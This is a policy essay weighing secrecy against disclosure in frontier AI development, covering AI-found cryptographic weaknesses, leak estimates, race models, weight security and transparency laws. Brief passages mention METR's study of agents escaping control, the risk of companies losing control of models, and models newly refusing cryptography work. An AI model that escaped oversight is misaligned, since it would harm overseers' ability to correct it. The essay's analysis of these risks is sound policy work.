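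Mowshowitz thinks the pause gains between a few months and a year or two before Chinese developers have models that can make the same discoveries, and he guesses about 12 months. One of the Reuters sources pointed out that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put China only 90 days behind. That would be two thirds of the American lead, but the lead is probably longer than 90 days because the companies found these weaknesses with unreleased models.

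Pausing research also differs from banning its publication. IBM and GCHQ knew what they were hiding. A company that stops looking for weaknesses has no findings for a spy to steal, but it also doesn't know which systems are about to fail. Mowshowitz adds that models keep improving during a pause, so many weaknesses could be found in quick succession once anyone resumes the work.

Cryptographers' main objection is that they learn which codes to trust by attacking them. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner at MIT, makes this argument (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*), and Anthropic and OpenAI cited her with approval in their joint statement. The example of SIKE, a candidate for the new post-quantum standards, supports her. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer and published the attack before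 anyone had come to depend on it. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on such work would leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. He also notes that AI is finding weaknesses in algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, although Anthropic and OpenAI say their own discoveries don't affect the official post-quantum standards.

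Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, worries about who will still be able to do research. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while startups and universities lose access to the best tools. Some of his colleagues have already found that AI models refuse work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards may block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory. Foreign researchers could fare worst under the proposed clearances. One of the Reuters sources said the government might classify some cryptographers' own work in a way that bars them from reading it.

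Grubbs also suspects the NSA's motives, and claims that it has wanted to stifle independent cryptography for half a century. The events of 1977 to 1989 give him some support. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so seeing new weaknesses first would be useful to it even if nobody ever repaired them. But in December it issued its public warning sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against his suspicion.

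The proposed rules would probably not meet all of the Corson panel's conditions. AI cryptography is developing quickly, has direct intelligence uses, and would soon benefit a rival. But Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, within months of each other, and they point out that "American labs are not the only research labs." The United States may be the only source today, but it is unlikely to remain so for long.

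### What determined how much time secrecy gained

| Secret | Who could have found it | Scarce equipment needed? | Time gained | Could the delay be used for repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic atomic bomb design | Any government with good physicists by the 1960s | Only to build the bomb | Little against the Soviet Union | No |
| Hydrogen bomb idea | A few governments, later also amateurs | Only to build the bomb | About 3 years against the Soviet Union, 28 against the public | No |
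| Public-key methods | A few dozen researchers | No | About 3 years | Nothing to repair |
| IBM's attack on ciphers | A few specialists | No | About 16 years | Yes, and IBM did so at once |
| Weaknesses that AI found in 2026 | Companies with frontier models, and perhaps mathematicians | Yes, for now | Perhaps a few months to 2 years | Yes, but it takes years |

How long a discovery stays secret depends heavily on how many other groups are capable of making it. Suppose that n groups work on a problem independently, that each would need T years on average, and that each group's chance of success stays the same from month to month. The average wait until one of them succeeds is T ÷ n years. For example, if each would need five years on average, the first of five groups would succeed in one year on average. Few people outside the intelligence agencies studied ciphers in 1974, which helps explain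 why IBM's secret lasted. Today there are thousands of cryptographers, and AI may let each of them work much faster.

Restrictions can work even when many people are capable of the research, if the equipment is scarce. By the 1970s, thousands of physicists could have designed an atomic bomb, but few governments could make plutonium. In 2026 the scarce equipment is a frontier model and the chips to run it, which is why a request to three companies could stop so much research at once. The advantage of controlling this equipment shrinks much faster than it did with plutonium, because downloadable models match earlier closed ones within months.

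Whether the delay is useful depends on how long repairs take. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027. Most organisations will need longer. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's warning came a month before a January 1 deadline for national security systems. The government's plan for other federal systems discourages the old methods only after 2030 and forbids them after 2035.

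The same simple model gives a sense of the difference. The chance that nobody has made the discovery after t years is e^(−nt/T). With five groups that would each need five years, it is 61% after six months and only 2% after four years:

e^(−5 × 0.5 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.61

e^(−5 × 4 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.02

The numbers are invented, and the real chances are probably worse because better models will shorten the time each group needs. Judging by these numbers, a pause can protect an organisation that replaces its encryption within months but will do little for one that follows the timetable to 2030.

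The historical cases may make secrecy look weaker than it is, because GCHQ or the NSA may have made discoveries in the 1970s that nobody has repeated. The delays in the table mostly measure the time until publication. Soviet cryptographers may have found IBM's attack long before 1990 and kept it secret for the same reasons.

Replacing the encryption cannot protect all the data exposed by the 2026 weaknesses, because it protects only messages sent afterwards. The NSA warns that foreign governments are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. For data they have already copied, a delay helps only if the contents lose their value before someone breaks the encryption.

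## Does publishing progress data help rivals?

A rival that obtained the cryptographic weaknesses found in 2026 could use them directly. Progress data is less useful, because knowing a test score or a measured gain in research speed isn't enough to reproduce the result. It could still help indirectly if the rival decided to spend more because of it or found clues in it about where to look. Daniel Kokotajlo used to think this danger outweighed the benefits of openness, and in April 2025 he explained why he had changed his mind.

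### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo had believed that openness about AGI would set off an intense race. He expected the winner to be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to take power from others. He now thinks that much of this race is happening anyway. His post for the AI Futures Project comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals will race about as hard as they can, whatever an American company announces.
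2. The Chinese government will find out what is happening anyway, even if it doesn't get the weights or the code.
3. The facts he wants published would mostly be things Beijing already knew, or things that wouldn't help it go faster.
4. Secrecy therefore mainly keeps the public and outside scientists in the dark.

The third premise comes from a footnote in which Kokotajlo considers disclosing both what a company's internal models can do and its safety case, meaning its explanation of why its AI isn't dangerous. He thinks Beijing would learn most of what the models can do through spying and hacking anyway, and that safety arguments "don't help them race faster". He expects company leaders and the White House to exaggerate the harm of publishing.

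He wants companies to publish the scores of their best internal models and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models, but keep the weights secret. Otherwise, he predicts, only a few dozen people will be responsible for judging whether the most powerful AI is trustworthy. With disclosure, he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking. He writes that he isn't confident in any of this.

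Even if rivals are already racing and news of progress wouldn't motivate them further, they could still use it to learn what works and waste less effort.

### How hard are rivals racing?

In 2024 there was reason to doubt that China was racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that year in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that the Chinese leadership probably didn't yet take AGI seriously enough to make its most extreme spying efforts. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, an essay critical of race advocates, remarked that "it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing".

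China is probably trying harder now. US intelligence wrote in March 2026 that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. But Chinese companies are short of chips, so extra motivation wouldn't help them much. The government could respond more, by spending more or moving scarce chips to its best company. The first premise is therefore more plausible for Chinese companies than for the Chinese state.

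American companies aren't racing as hard as they can either. Anthropic has built a model it doesn't plan to release, and three companies have reportedly stopped their codebreaking work. A company that holds something back can change its mind when it hears that a competitor is ahead.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began, makes a weaker, more defensible claim. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that the people most eager to scale up AI were already pushing so hard that extra enthusiasm would have diminishing returns. They lacked computing power and trained scientists, which another announcement wouldn't supply. This seems right for an ordinary test score, but it is less convincing for news that could change a government's priorities, such as a credible measurement that AI has doubled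 the speed of research.

### Who would find out anyway?

The 2023 hack of OpenAI's staff forum suggests that the second premise is plausible for short facts about American companies. But an agency can learn a fact without passing it on to the people who make decisions.

Publication can help a rival that already has the information. In his essay, Aschenbrenner argued that American companies were practically giving their secrets away and that Beijing hadn't grasped how important AGI was. If both were true, Chinese spies could have had the evidence while Chinese leaders ignored it, and a loud public announcement might have made those leaders take it seriously.

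The premise also covers only one rival, China. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, and the small companies and volunteers who build open-weight models don't have spy agencies, so any of them might learn more from a publication than China would.

Outsiders apparently missed Anthropic's acceleration for most of a year, which is good evidence for the conclusion that secrecy keeps the public from knowing about AI progress. But it also keeps competitors from knowing, so Kokotajlo still has to show that informing them would do little harm.

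### The argument under the post

One commenter on the AI Futures Project post expected Kokotajlo's proposals to speed up other developers considerably by pointing them to the right research, helping them raise very large investments, and enabling distillation. The commenter also doubted that American companies spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

Another reader thought that rivals hardly need to be told what to work on. Anyone who heard that a company was three to nine months ahead could guess that its models handled longer tasks, remembered more and made fewer false statements, because everybody is working on those problems. As an example of how easily people find such ideas, Christiano notes that within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning step by step.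 But they had GPT-3 to experiment with, so the example suggests that access to a model spreads ideas quickly and is little evidence of what people could do with a score alone.

The worry about investment is harder to dismiss, because investors may well give more money to a second company after seeing what the first has achieved. But secrecy prevents only some of this, because companies disclose good news when they want to raise money, as Anthropic did in its filing for a stock market listing.

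Christiano also argues that early investment uses up easy improvements and so slows progress later. His rough guess is that speeding up AI by one day now gives back half a day later. He thinks a day later, when AI is more powerful and people take the risks more seriously, is worth about twice as much for preparation. On these guesses the loss and the gain cancel out:

−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0

Christiano made these guesses in 2023. If AI is now speeding up its own development, the valuable later period may already have begun, and his reasoning would be much less reassuring about accelerating progress.

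Distillation is a problem only for Kokotajlo's proposal to give outsiders access, since nobody can train a model on a published score. A second commenter replied that the company could monitor the researchers and limit how much each one used the model. Monitoring would help, but limits on use may help less than they seem to, because the Shanghai team described earlier needed only about 5,000 of o1's answers.

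On competition between American companies, the second commenter asked whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind. If the leader would use a long lead to get even further ahead, shortening that lead sacrifices little safety. The first commenter was sympathetic to this and didn't consider the remaining objections very strong, but one deserves more attention. Companies that care about safety may also be better at keeping secrets, so they could lose the most from a rule that makes everyone disclose.

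*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024), a paper on warning governments about a model's dangerous abilities before its release, takes the competitive risk more seriously. It warns that disclosure could encourage developers to behave less responsibly and prefers giving the information to government AI safety institutes. This would avoid alerting competitors but exclude most of the scientists Kokotajlo wants to involve.

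### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

"Openness" can mean publishing a score or publishing the methods used to achieve it. Nick Bostrom analysed these separately in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when leading companies still published much of their research.

Bostrom worried mainly about the publication of methods and program code. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. This makes it harder for any of them to pause. Suppose making an AI safe takes six months of work after it is otherwise finished. A company with a one-year lead can do that work and still be ahead, while a company with a two-month lead will fall behind. Safety measures that make a model slower or less capable are also harder to adopt when the lead is small.

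He was more ambivalent about progress data. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but could make the race worse in some models. However, the benefits for planning don't require technical details. People can prepare for an AI that does most office work without knowing how anyone trained it.

Outside scrutiny may also help safety more than it helps speed. Bostrom pointed out that developers can fool themselves more easily about whether an AI is safe than about what it can do, because they get more objective feedback on ability. They can see when a model fails to write a program, but they may miss a hidden safety flaw for months. This supports Kokotajlo's compromise of opening the safety arguments to criticism while withholding the weights.

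Bostrom added that openness about capabilities would make it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project. Whether or not a takeover would be good, the prospect of one gives companies another reason to keep their capabilities secret.

### The case for tight secrecy

Aschenbrenner wants American companies to protect their AI secrets as carefully as the government protects the designs of its newest bombers. His argument in Situational Awareness is mainly about training methods. He estimated that better methods make training about three times as efficient every year. Two years of methods that a rival doesn't have would therefore be worth about ten times as much computing power:

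10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

He regards a long lead as a safety margin. A company that was one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making sure that a superhuman AI was under control, while one that was only a month or two ahead would have to rush. He concedes that security measures might slow American research by 10%, but he would rather work at 90% speed and keep the results than work at full speed for everyone's benefit.

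Aschenbrenner thinks methods can be kept secret because perhaps only dozens of people at a company need to know the important details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms also keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Kokotajlo's group is more pessimistic. Its rough guess in the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is that 14% of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers lived at a secure site and weren't allowed to leave. If nearly all research were public, the group guesses that 67% would leak rather than 100%, because some progress comes from large datasets that would stay private. The group says its members aren't security experts.

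Events since 2024 don't settle the matter. Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. By 2026 the best downloadable Chinese models trailed by only about three to eight months. The gap may be small because secrets leaked, as he predicted, or because he underestimated Chinese researchers.

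Critics have also questioned the purpose of the American lead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of a race to say what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China, since China would soon catch up. A lead makes the world safer only if the company that has it slows down, and the company could just as well use it to go faster. However, *Total research transparency would be nice* concedes that publishing everything would give up a large part of the American lead.

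None of this is a good reason to hide progress data. Aschenbrenner, who wants to protect weights and methods, published his own estimates of how fast AI was improving. He and Kokotajlo could both accept a company that publishes its internal test scores and keeps everything else secret.

### What does one publication cost?

The cost depends partly on what a rival would have learned without the publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper on publishing AI research that people could misuse, calls this "counterfactual possession". A simple formula combines it with three other quantities:

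cost = u × (q × d + (1 − q) × T)

- q is the chance that the rival would learn the fact anyway.
- d is the number of months until it would do so.
- T is the number of months the fact stays useful.
- u is the progress, in months, that the rival gains from each month of knowing it.

If the rival would have learned the fact anyway, publication gives it d extra months of knowledge. If it wouldn't have, publication gives it all T months. The following inputs are illustrative, not estimates. Take a headline result that spies would probably pick up within a month and that is of little practical use:

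0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6) = 0.075 months

This is a little over two days. Now take a technical finding that is harder to steal, stays useful for a year and saves the rival a lot of work:

0.3 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12) = 2.4 months

If the leader is six months ahead, the headline costs it about 1% of its lead and the technical finding 40%. To see which input matters most, one can take each case and swap in a single value from the other:

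| Input swapped | Headline result (0.075 months before the swap) | Technical finding (2.4 months before the swap) |
|---|---|---|
| u, progress gained per month | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| d, delay until the rival learns it | 0.21 | 1.95 |
| q, chance the rival learns it anyway | 0.175 | 1.44 |
| T, time the fact stays useful | 0.105 | 1.5 |

In both cases, the usefulness of the fact, u, makes the biggest difference. The chance that the rival finds out anyway matters less, although most of the public argument is about it. Even if a foreign agency had no chance of learning the headline result otherwise, the rival would gain only 0.3 months, or about nine days, from its publication. Even if the agency were certain to steal the technical finding after four months, the rival would still gain 1.2 months from its immediate publication.

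Kokotajlo's footnote is therefore more important to his case than his claim about Chinese spies. If internal scores and safety arguments don't help anyone build better models, publishing them does little harm even if the spies can't steal them.

It is also cheap with respect to domestic competitors. Suppose an American company had only a 50% chance of hearing the headline result through gossip, and that this would take three months:

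0.05 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6) = 0.225 months

That is three times the cost for a rival with good spies, but still only about a week.

Nobody has measured u, which depends on how much detail a company gives. A company that says "AI has doubled our research speed" tells competitors that automation is worth pursuing, which most already believe. But if it also lists which research tasks the AI took over, and in what order, it could save a competitor months of experiments. Anthropic evidently drew a similar distinction when it let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted much of the evidence.

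The formula also combines motivation and information into one number. If an announcement persuaded Beijing to double its spending on AI, u could be large even if the announced fact had no technical content. Christiano's overall guess, which he calls wild, is that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding things up. One reason is that people who work with language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so outsiders learn the most from a publication.

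### What publication adds when agencies already know

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Secret intelligence can't create common knowledge. Suppose two senators each read a classified note saying that AI has doubled a company's research speed. Neither can mention it in public, and each may be unsure whether the other has read it or believes it. Once the company publishes the figure, both can cite it in a hearing, and voters can ask them what they plan to do about it.

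Publication can also confirm a rumour. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought investors and people in the industry already more or less knew what was happening, but that everyone else could dismiss it as hype for lack of credible sources. Events in 2026 support this, since it took METR's assessment of Anthropic to make professional forecasters revise their predictions.

Foreign agencies benefit from confirmation too. A company can't make a claim credible to Congress without also making it more credible to the Chinese government. A signed assessment by an outside group, for example, would reassure Chinese analysts, much as a second spy's account of the plutonium bomb reassured Soviet leaders.

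Secrecy hurts outside checking most. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR staff member, describes how secrecy limited METR's study of AI agents at four companies. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of agents escaping control. It couldn't ask companies to describe their training process in detail, though the answers might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers companies did give. For months, only a small group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. When a wider circle of experts saw the material, they quickly raised new considerations.

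The companies redacted little of importance, so secrecy probably harmed the thinking behind the final text more than the text itself. Publishing scores would solve only part of this problem, because researchers could see that a model had improved but not whether it was safe. To find that out, they would need access to the model and often to details of its training.

Publication may also pressure people to act. Christiano thinks policymakers respond more to clarity and consensus than investors do, because investors are already enthusiastic. That is why IFP recommends that companies publicly share information on trends and risks in research automation. But a government alarmed by a foreign rival's progress might respond by cutting safety requirements to help its own companies. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also warns that a company that has to publish everything may avoid research that would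 make it look bad, such as tests of whether its models misbehave.

Even a warning with no technical content, such as instructions or test scores, can affect competition. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) analyses warnings that reach both a competitor and the people who could reduce the danger. The competitor can infer something about how far the sender has got. A company with a real breakthrough therefore has a reason to stay silent when its warning would be most useful.

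### Does openness calm a race or speed it up?

Fear of a rival's progress can speed up a race even when the rival is far behind. Some Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that this had happened to them. Accurate information might have calmed them, but it would alarm a company that wrongly believed it was ahead.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026) uses game theory to model two companies whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would end the profits of both. Each company would like to stop, but would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. If news travels very slowly, a company that stops can't expect the other to follow in time, so both may race until the disaster happens. If news travels fast enough and each company knows that the other is rational, they eventually stop.

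More transparency doesn't always help, however. *Racing to Ruin*, quoted by Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, calls it "double-edged". When companies trust each other moderately, they lose less by waiting for confirmation if news travels somewhat faster, so each waits for the other to stop first. Stopping becomes attractive again only when news travels faster still. If trust is low, the companies race to disaster anyway. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that a slowdown would need both shared information and ways to verify it.

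*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. When either company's ability exceeds it, both face a risk of disaster that grows with the excess. The companies always race if the risk is low and always hold back if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, and holding back is harder to sustain if each company can hide its internal progress until it releases a model. A company that broke an informal understanding would then have a head start before anyone noticed. Publishing internal scores would shorten that head start.

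Both models include only two companies, which agree on how dangerous the technology is. Real companies disagree about that. Evidence of danger might therefore do more to slow a race than evidence of speed, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a high enough risk makes both companies hold back.

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency is meant to change what companies gain from racing by requiring any company that uses a model internally to let researchers at competing companies use it too. Suppose Anthropic had the best model for coding and Google DeepMind had better data for training models to do science. Today Anthropic could use its coding model to speed up its own research and overtake DeepMind in science as well. Under the proposal, DeepMind could also use Anthropic's model and combine it with its own data. Companies would then have less reason to spend heavily on AI that automates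 research, because they couldn't keep the advantage to themselves.

*Peter Jordan's quick takes* similarly suggests that better security at AI companies could make things worse, because nobody would invest much in a model that anyone could easily steal. The evidence so far counts against this view. Downloadable models catch up with closed ones within months, yet companies still spend enormous sums, including the $15 billion a year that Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power. A few months of exclusive use seem to be worth a lot. Internal model transparency would remove even that lead over competitors, so it might discourage investment more.

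The proposal has drawbacks, which its author partly acknowledges. It would probably speed up AI in the short term by letting weaker companies back into the race, and having more competitors would make a slowdown harder to arrange. Coding models also earn a lot of money, so companies would keep improving them. Regulators would have to check that a company wasn't giving competitors a weakened version or charging them absurd prices. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could go on automating their research without sharing anything. China might join an agreement, since a country that is behind gains the most from access to the leader's models, but the United States might refuse for the same reason.

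Publishing progress data would be much easier to arrange, but it doesn't change the incentives in the same way. If Anthropic announces that its AI has doubled its research speed, DeepMind learns that it needs a similar tool but still has to build one. The announcement could intensify the race unless the companies, or their governments, have a way to agree on a slower pace.

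## Which information can secrecy still protect, and at what cost?

A company can publish how much AI speeds up its research and still keep its model and training methods secret, if it can protect them. How well it can protect them depends partly on how much information a thief or a talkative employee would have to take out. A test result is short enough to remember, and a good description of a new training method might fill ten pages, or about 30,000 characters. At one megabyte per second, the rate the AI Futures Project would allow for data leaving a secure site, sending those pages out would take 0.03 seconds, while sending a one-terabyte file of model weights would take eleven days.

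### Weights

Weights are the easiest of the five kinds of information to protect. A finished model is "a large file on a computer", as Situational Awareness puts it, so a company can keep it on a limited number of machines and control what leaves them. Customers and most employees don't need a copy, because they can use the model by sending it questions.

Weights are also the most harmful information to lose. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, points out that a thief can remove the safeguards a company trained into its model. The AI Futures Project adds, in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, that this takes far less computing power than training an unsafe model from scratch, even for someone who has the original training code. A better model may replace the stolen one within months, but the company can't get the copy back.

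The public loses little when a company keeps a model's weights secret but sells access to the model, though researchers who study its internal workings lose more. The AI Futures Project thinks training code and data would be more useful for checking a model than the weights, which it calls "an uninterpretable pile of numbers". One commenter on its response disagreed and would rather have the weights for an audit today, because more of the existing techniques work on weights alone. Companies could let researchers study the weights on secure premises.

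### Training methods

Methods are harder to protect, some much more so than others. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that drew on 20 experts, attributes the difference to how complicated the method is, how many people need to know it, where they record it, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, but the experts thought the core idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The study found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend.

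The usual remedy is to tell fewer people. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. With 50 people the secret has a 61% chance of surviving the year, and with 500 people less than 1%:

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007

But engineers often need to know a method to use it, and colleagues who don't know it can't improve it or notice its mistakes.

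A stolen method can also be more valuable than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every later model. The study estimates that better methods brought a roughly threefold gain each year between 2012 and 2023, which is similar to Aschenbrenner's estimate. However, a method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, and some give an advantage for only a few weeks before a competitor finds them too.

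Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier companies could adopt the basic protections for methods fairly easily. Stopping a leading state agency would require isolated facilities, government-style background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow research more than protecting weights does, because methods come up in everyday conversations and documents. They therefore give the example of a company that protects its weights against state agencies (the fourth of RAND's five levels) and its methods only against ordinary professional hackers (the second).

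### Results and plans

Customers can test a released model, so a company can at most withhold results that outsiders can't reproduce.

Secrecy can still protect the results of unreleased models, even after news of the models leaks. The employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 revealed that much stronger models existed, but readers still had no scores or dates. A foreign agency with a good informant may get the scores and dates too, while the public has only a rumour. This protection ends when the company releases the model or a competitor catches up.

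A company can easily hide its plans for a new data center until it has to seek permits or money. It can keep secret what it will train there, and when, for much longer because fewer people have to know.

### Four ways to handle what a company knows

Full publication lets anyone check a claim and lets everyone discuss it, but it also gives rivals whatever technical help the material contains.

Redacted reports, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, give the public the conclusions and part of the evidence, but readers have to trust METR about the rest. Redaction may also become less reliable. Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, warns that language models may be good at guessing blacked-out words from the surrounding text and the size of the black box, which reveals their length. Two Canadian oversight bodies replace some secret passages with a short general description in square brackets,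 which at least hides the length. Klein was writing about intelligence documents, but AI companies could also use bracketed descriptions.

Reporting only to government gives the information to people who can act on it. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The proposal would fill a gap in the June 2026 executive order, which covers hacking skills but not research speed. But officials need help interpreting what they receive, and if the material is confidential, most of the experts who can discuss it with them work for the companies being regulated.

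Classification is the strictest regime, and it doesn't fit private companies well. Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so officials can't simply classify a company's research. (Atomic secrets and patent applications fall under separate laws.) If the government did take control of the research, staff would need security clearances, which normally go only to US citizens, so American companies would lose many of their best researchers or at least have to keep them from seeing the work.

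### What current laws require

Before 2026, disclosure in the United States depended mostly on companies' promises. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and recommended public reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

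California's SB 53, signed that September, includes the first and last of these. Its main duties apply to companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is closely modeled on it. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply.

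| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Published July 2025 |
| Public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic risks | Much the same | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Confidential | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports, normally within 15 days | Incident reports, within 72 hours | Full framework, model reports and incident reports, which go to the EU's AI Office |
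| Companies may redact | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar details | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |

When a company redacts a document, California requires it to keep the full version for five years and to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. Readers can then at least tell whether the missing material was a trade secret or a security detail.

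SB 53 is unusual in covering models that a company uses only internally. If Anthropic assesses whether its own use of Model 2 could cause a catastrophe, it has to send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. The public can't request that summary, and the law doesn't require the company to report how much the model speeds up research.

The rules on stolen model weights are weak. In California, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Companies that signed the EU code have promised to report serious security breaches, including weight theft, to the AI Office within five days. Neither set of rules requires companies to tell the public, so a theft could stay out of the news even if companies complied.

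None of these laws makes companies publish their training methods, though the AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data. The Act also lets the AI Office request technical documentation that covers training methods. European officials can therefore ask an American company about methods that an American agency has no general right to see, but they have to keep the answers confidential.

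### The AI Futures Project's four options

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, goes much further than any existing law. It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down AI, and describes a future in which they do so in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its transparency plan compares four ways of handling research under such a deal. The first three allow companies to train new models, and for each one the group made a rough guess of how much progress in training methods would leak.

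| Option | Who can see the research | Share of methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors at secure sites; the public gets redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who live on site and can't send information out | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, because the deal bans research that needs a lot of computing power | No estimate |

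The group prefers the first. Companies would still own their data centers, but research would take place at separate sites from those that serve customers. Weights, some training data and a few other sensitive details would go into a database that no person could read directly. Everything else, including code, instructions to the AI and the AI's written reasoning, would be available on request. The site would limit outgoing data, so people would bid at auction for the capacity to send data out. Anything that left would also go into a free public archive. Outsiders could buy computing time at the site and run their own experiments on the newest models.

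Under filtered transparency, researchers would go home each evening knowing the methods, which explains why the estimated leak is still 47%. The third option prevents this by keeping the researchers on site, but outsiders would have to trust the few auditors inside.

The estimates depend on which kinds of progress people can pass on. A new architecture or a better training algorithm spreads easily, but a huge collection of training tasks doesn't, nor does a method that works only with certain chips or at very large scale. If easily shared ideas made up two thirds of progress, and all of them leaked while nothing else did, the leaked share would be about 67%.

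The group, whose members are not security experts, calls the figures "very rough" and invites such experts to make their own forecasts. It also notes that a better forecast would include how long the leaks take. The delay matters because a method that leaks after three years may be worthless by then, while a leak after three weeks is almost equivalent to publication.

A calculation gives a sense of what is at stake. Assume that better methods make training three times as efficient each year, that the percentages apply to this growth, and that a covert project does no research of its own. After two years the open projects have improved by a factor of 9, and the covert project by:

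3^(2 × 0.67) ≈ 4.4 under total transparency

3^(2 × 0.47) ≈ 2.8 under filtered transparency

3^(2 × 0.14) ≈ 1.4 under algorithmic security

To get the same result as the leaders, the covert project would need about twice their computing power under total transparency and nearly seven times as much under algorithmic security. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the deal would be designed to slow the discovery of new methods and covert researchers would have ideas of their own.

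The group accepts that drawback because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently a member of the team, estimates about a 10% chance that a covert project secretly reaches AI that outperforms the top human experts before 2040. The commenter also estimates about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously weakens by then.

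### What critics say about it

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that compulsory publication would reduce the incentive to discover new methods. The AI Futures Project replies that it wants this effect, because nobody can undo the discovery of a dangerous method. That answers Krier's objection only if AI progress is too fast, and this is their underlying disagreement. Krier also cites Epoch AI's finding that methods have become less important relative to computing power. If that trend has continued, leaks would do less harm, but the public would also learn less of what matters from publication.

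Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other responses. Boaz Barak of OpenAI didn't agree with the whole plan but loved its push for more transparency. Others doubted that either government would accept it. A commenter on the group's reply to Krier argued that companies and states have such strong reasons to keep methods secret that they would obstruct or cheat. A member of the group answered that filtered transparency would be easier to achieve and that the rest of the plan could work with it.

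Friedman warns in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that either side could use inspections to collect intelligence. The plan aims to account for about 99% of the world's AI computing power, so inspectors would visit many sensitive places. This is a bigger problem for the filtered version than for total transparency, which leaves inspectors less to steal.

### What METR asks for

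METR has proposed more modest changes. In January 2025 it argued that a model can be dangerous before it is released, because someone might steal it, or the company might misuse it or lose control of it. It therefore wanted companies to test models earlier and be more open about what their internal models can do.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing evidence. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Many people want outside groups to verify companies' safety claims, but companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. An auditor's private verdict doesn't help other researchers develop one, because they need to see the evidence and argue about it.

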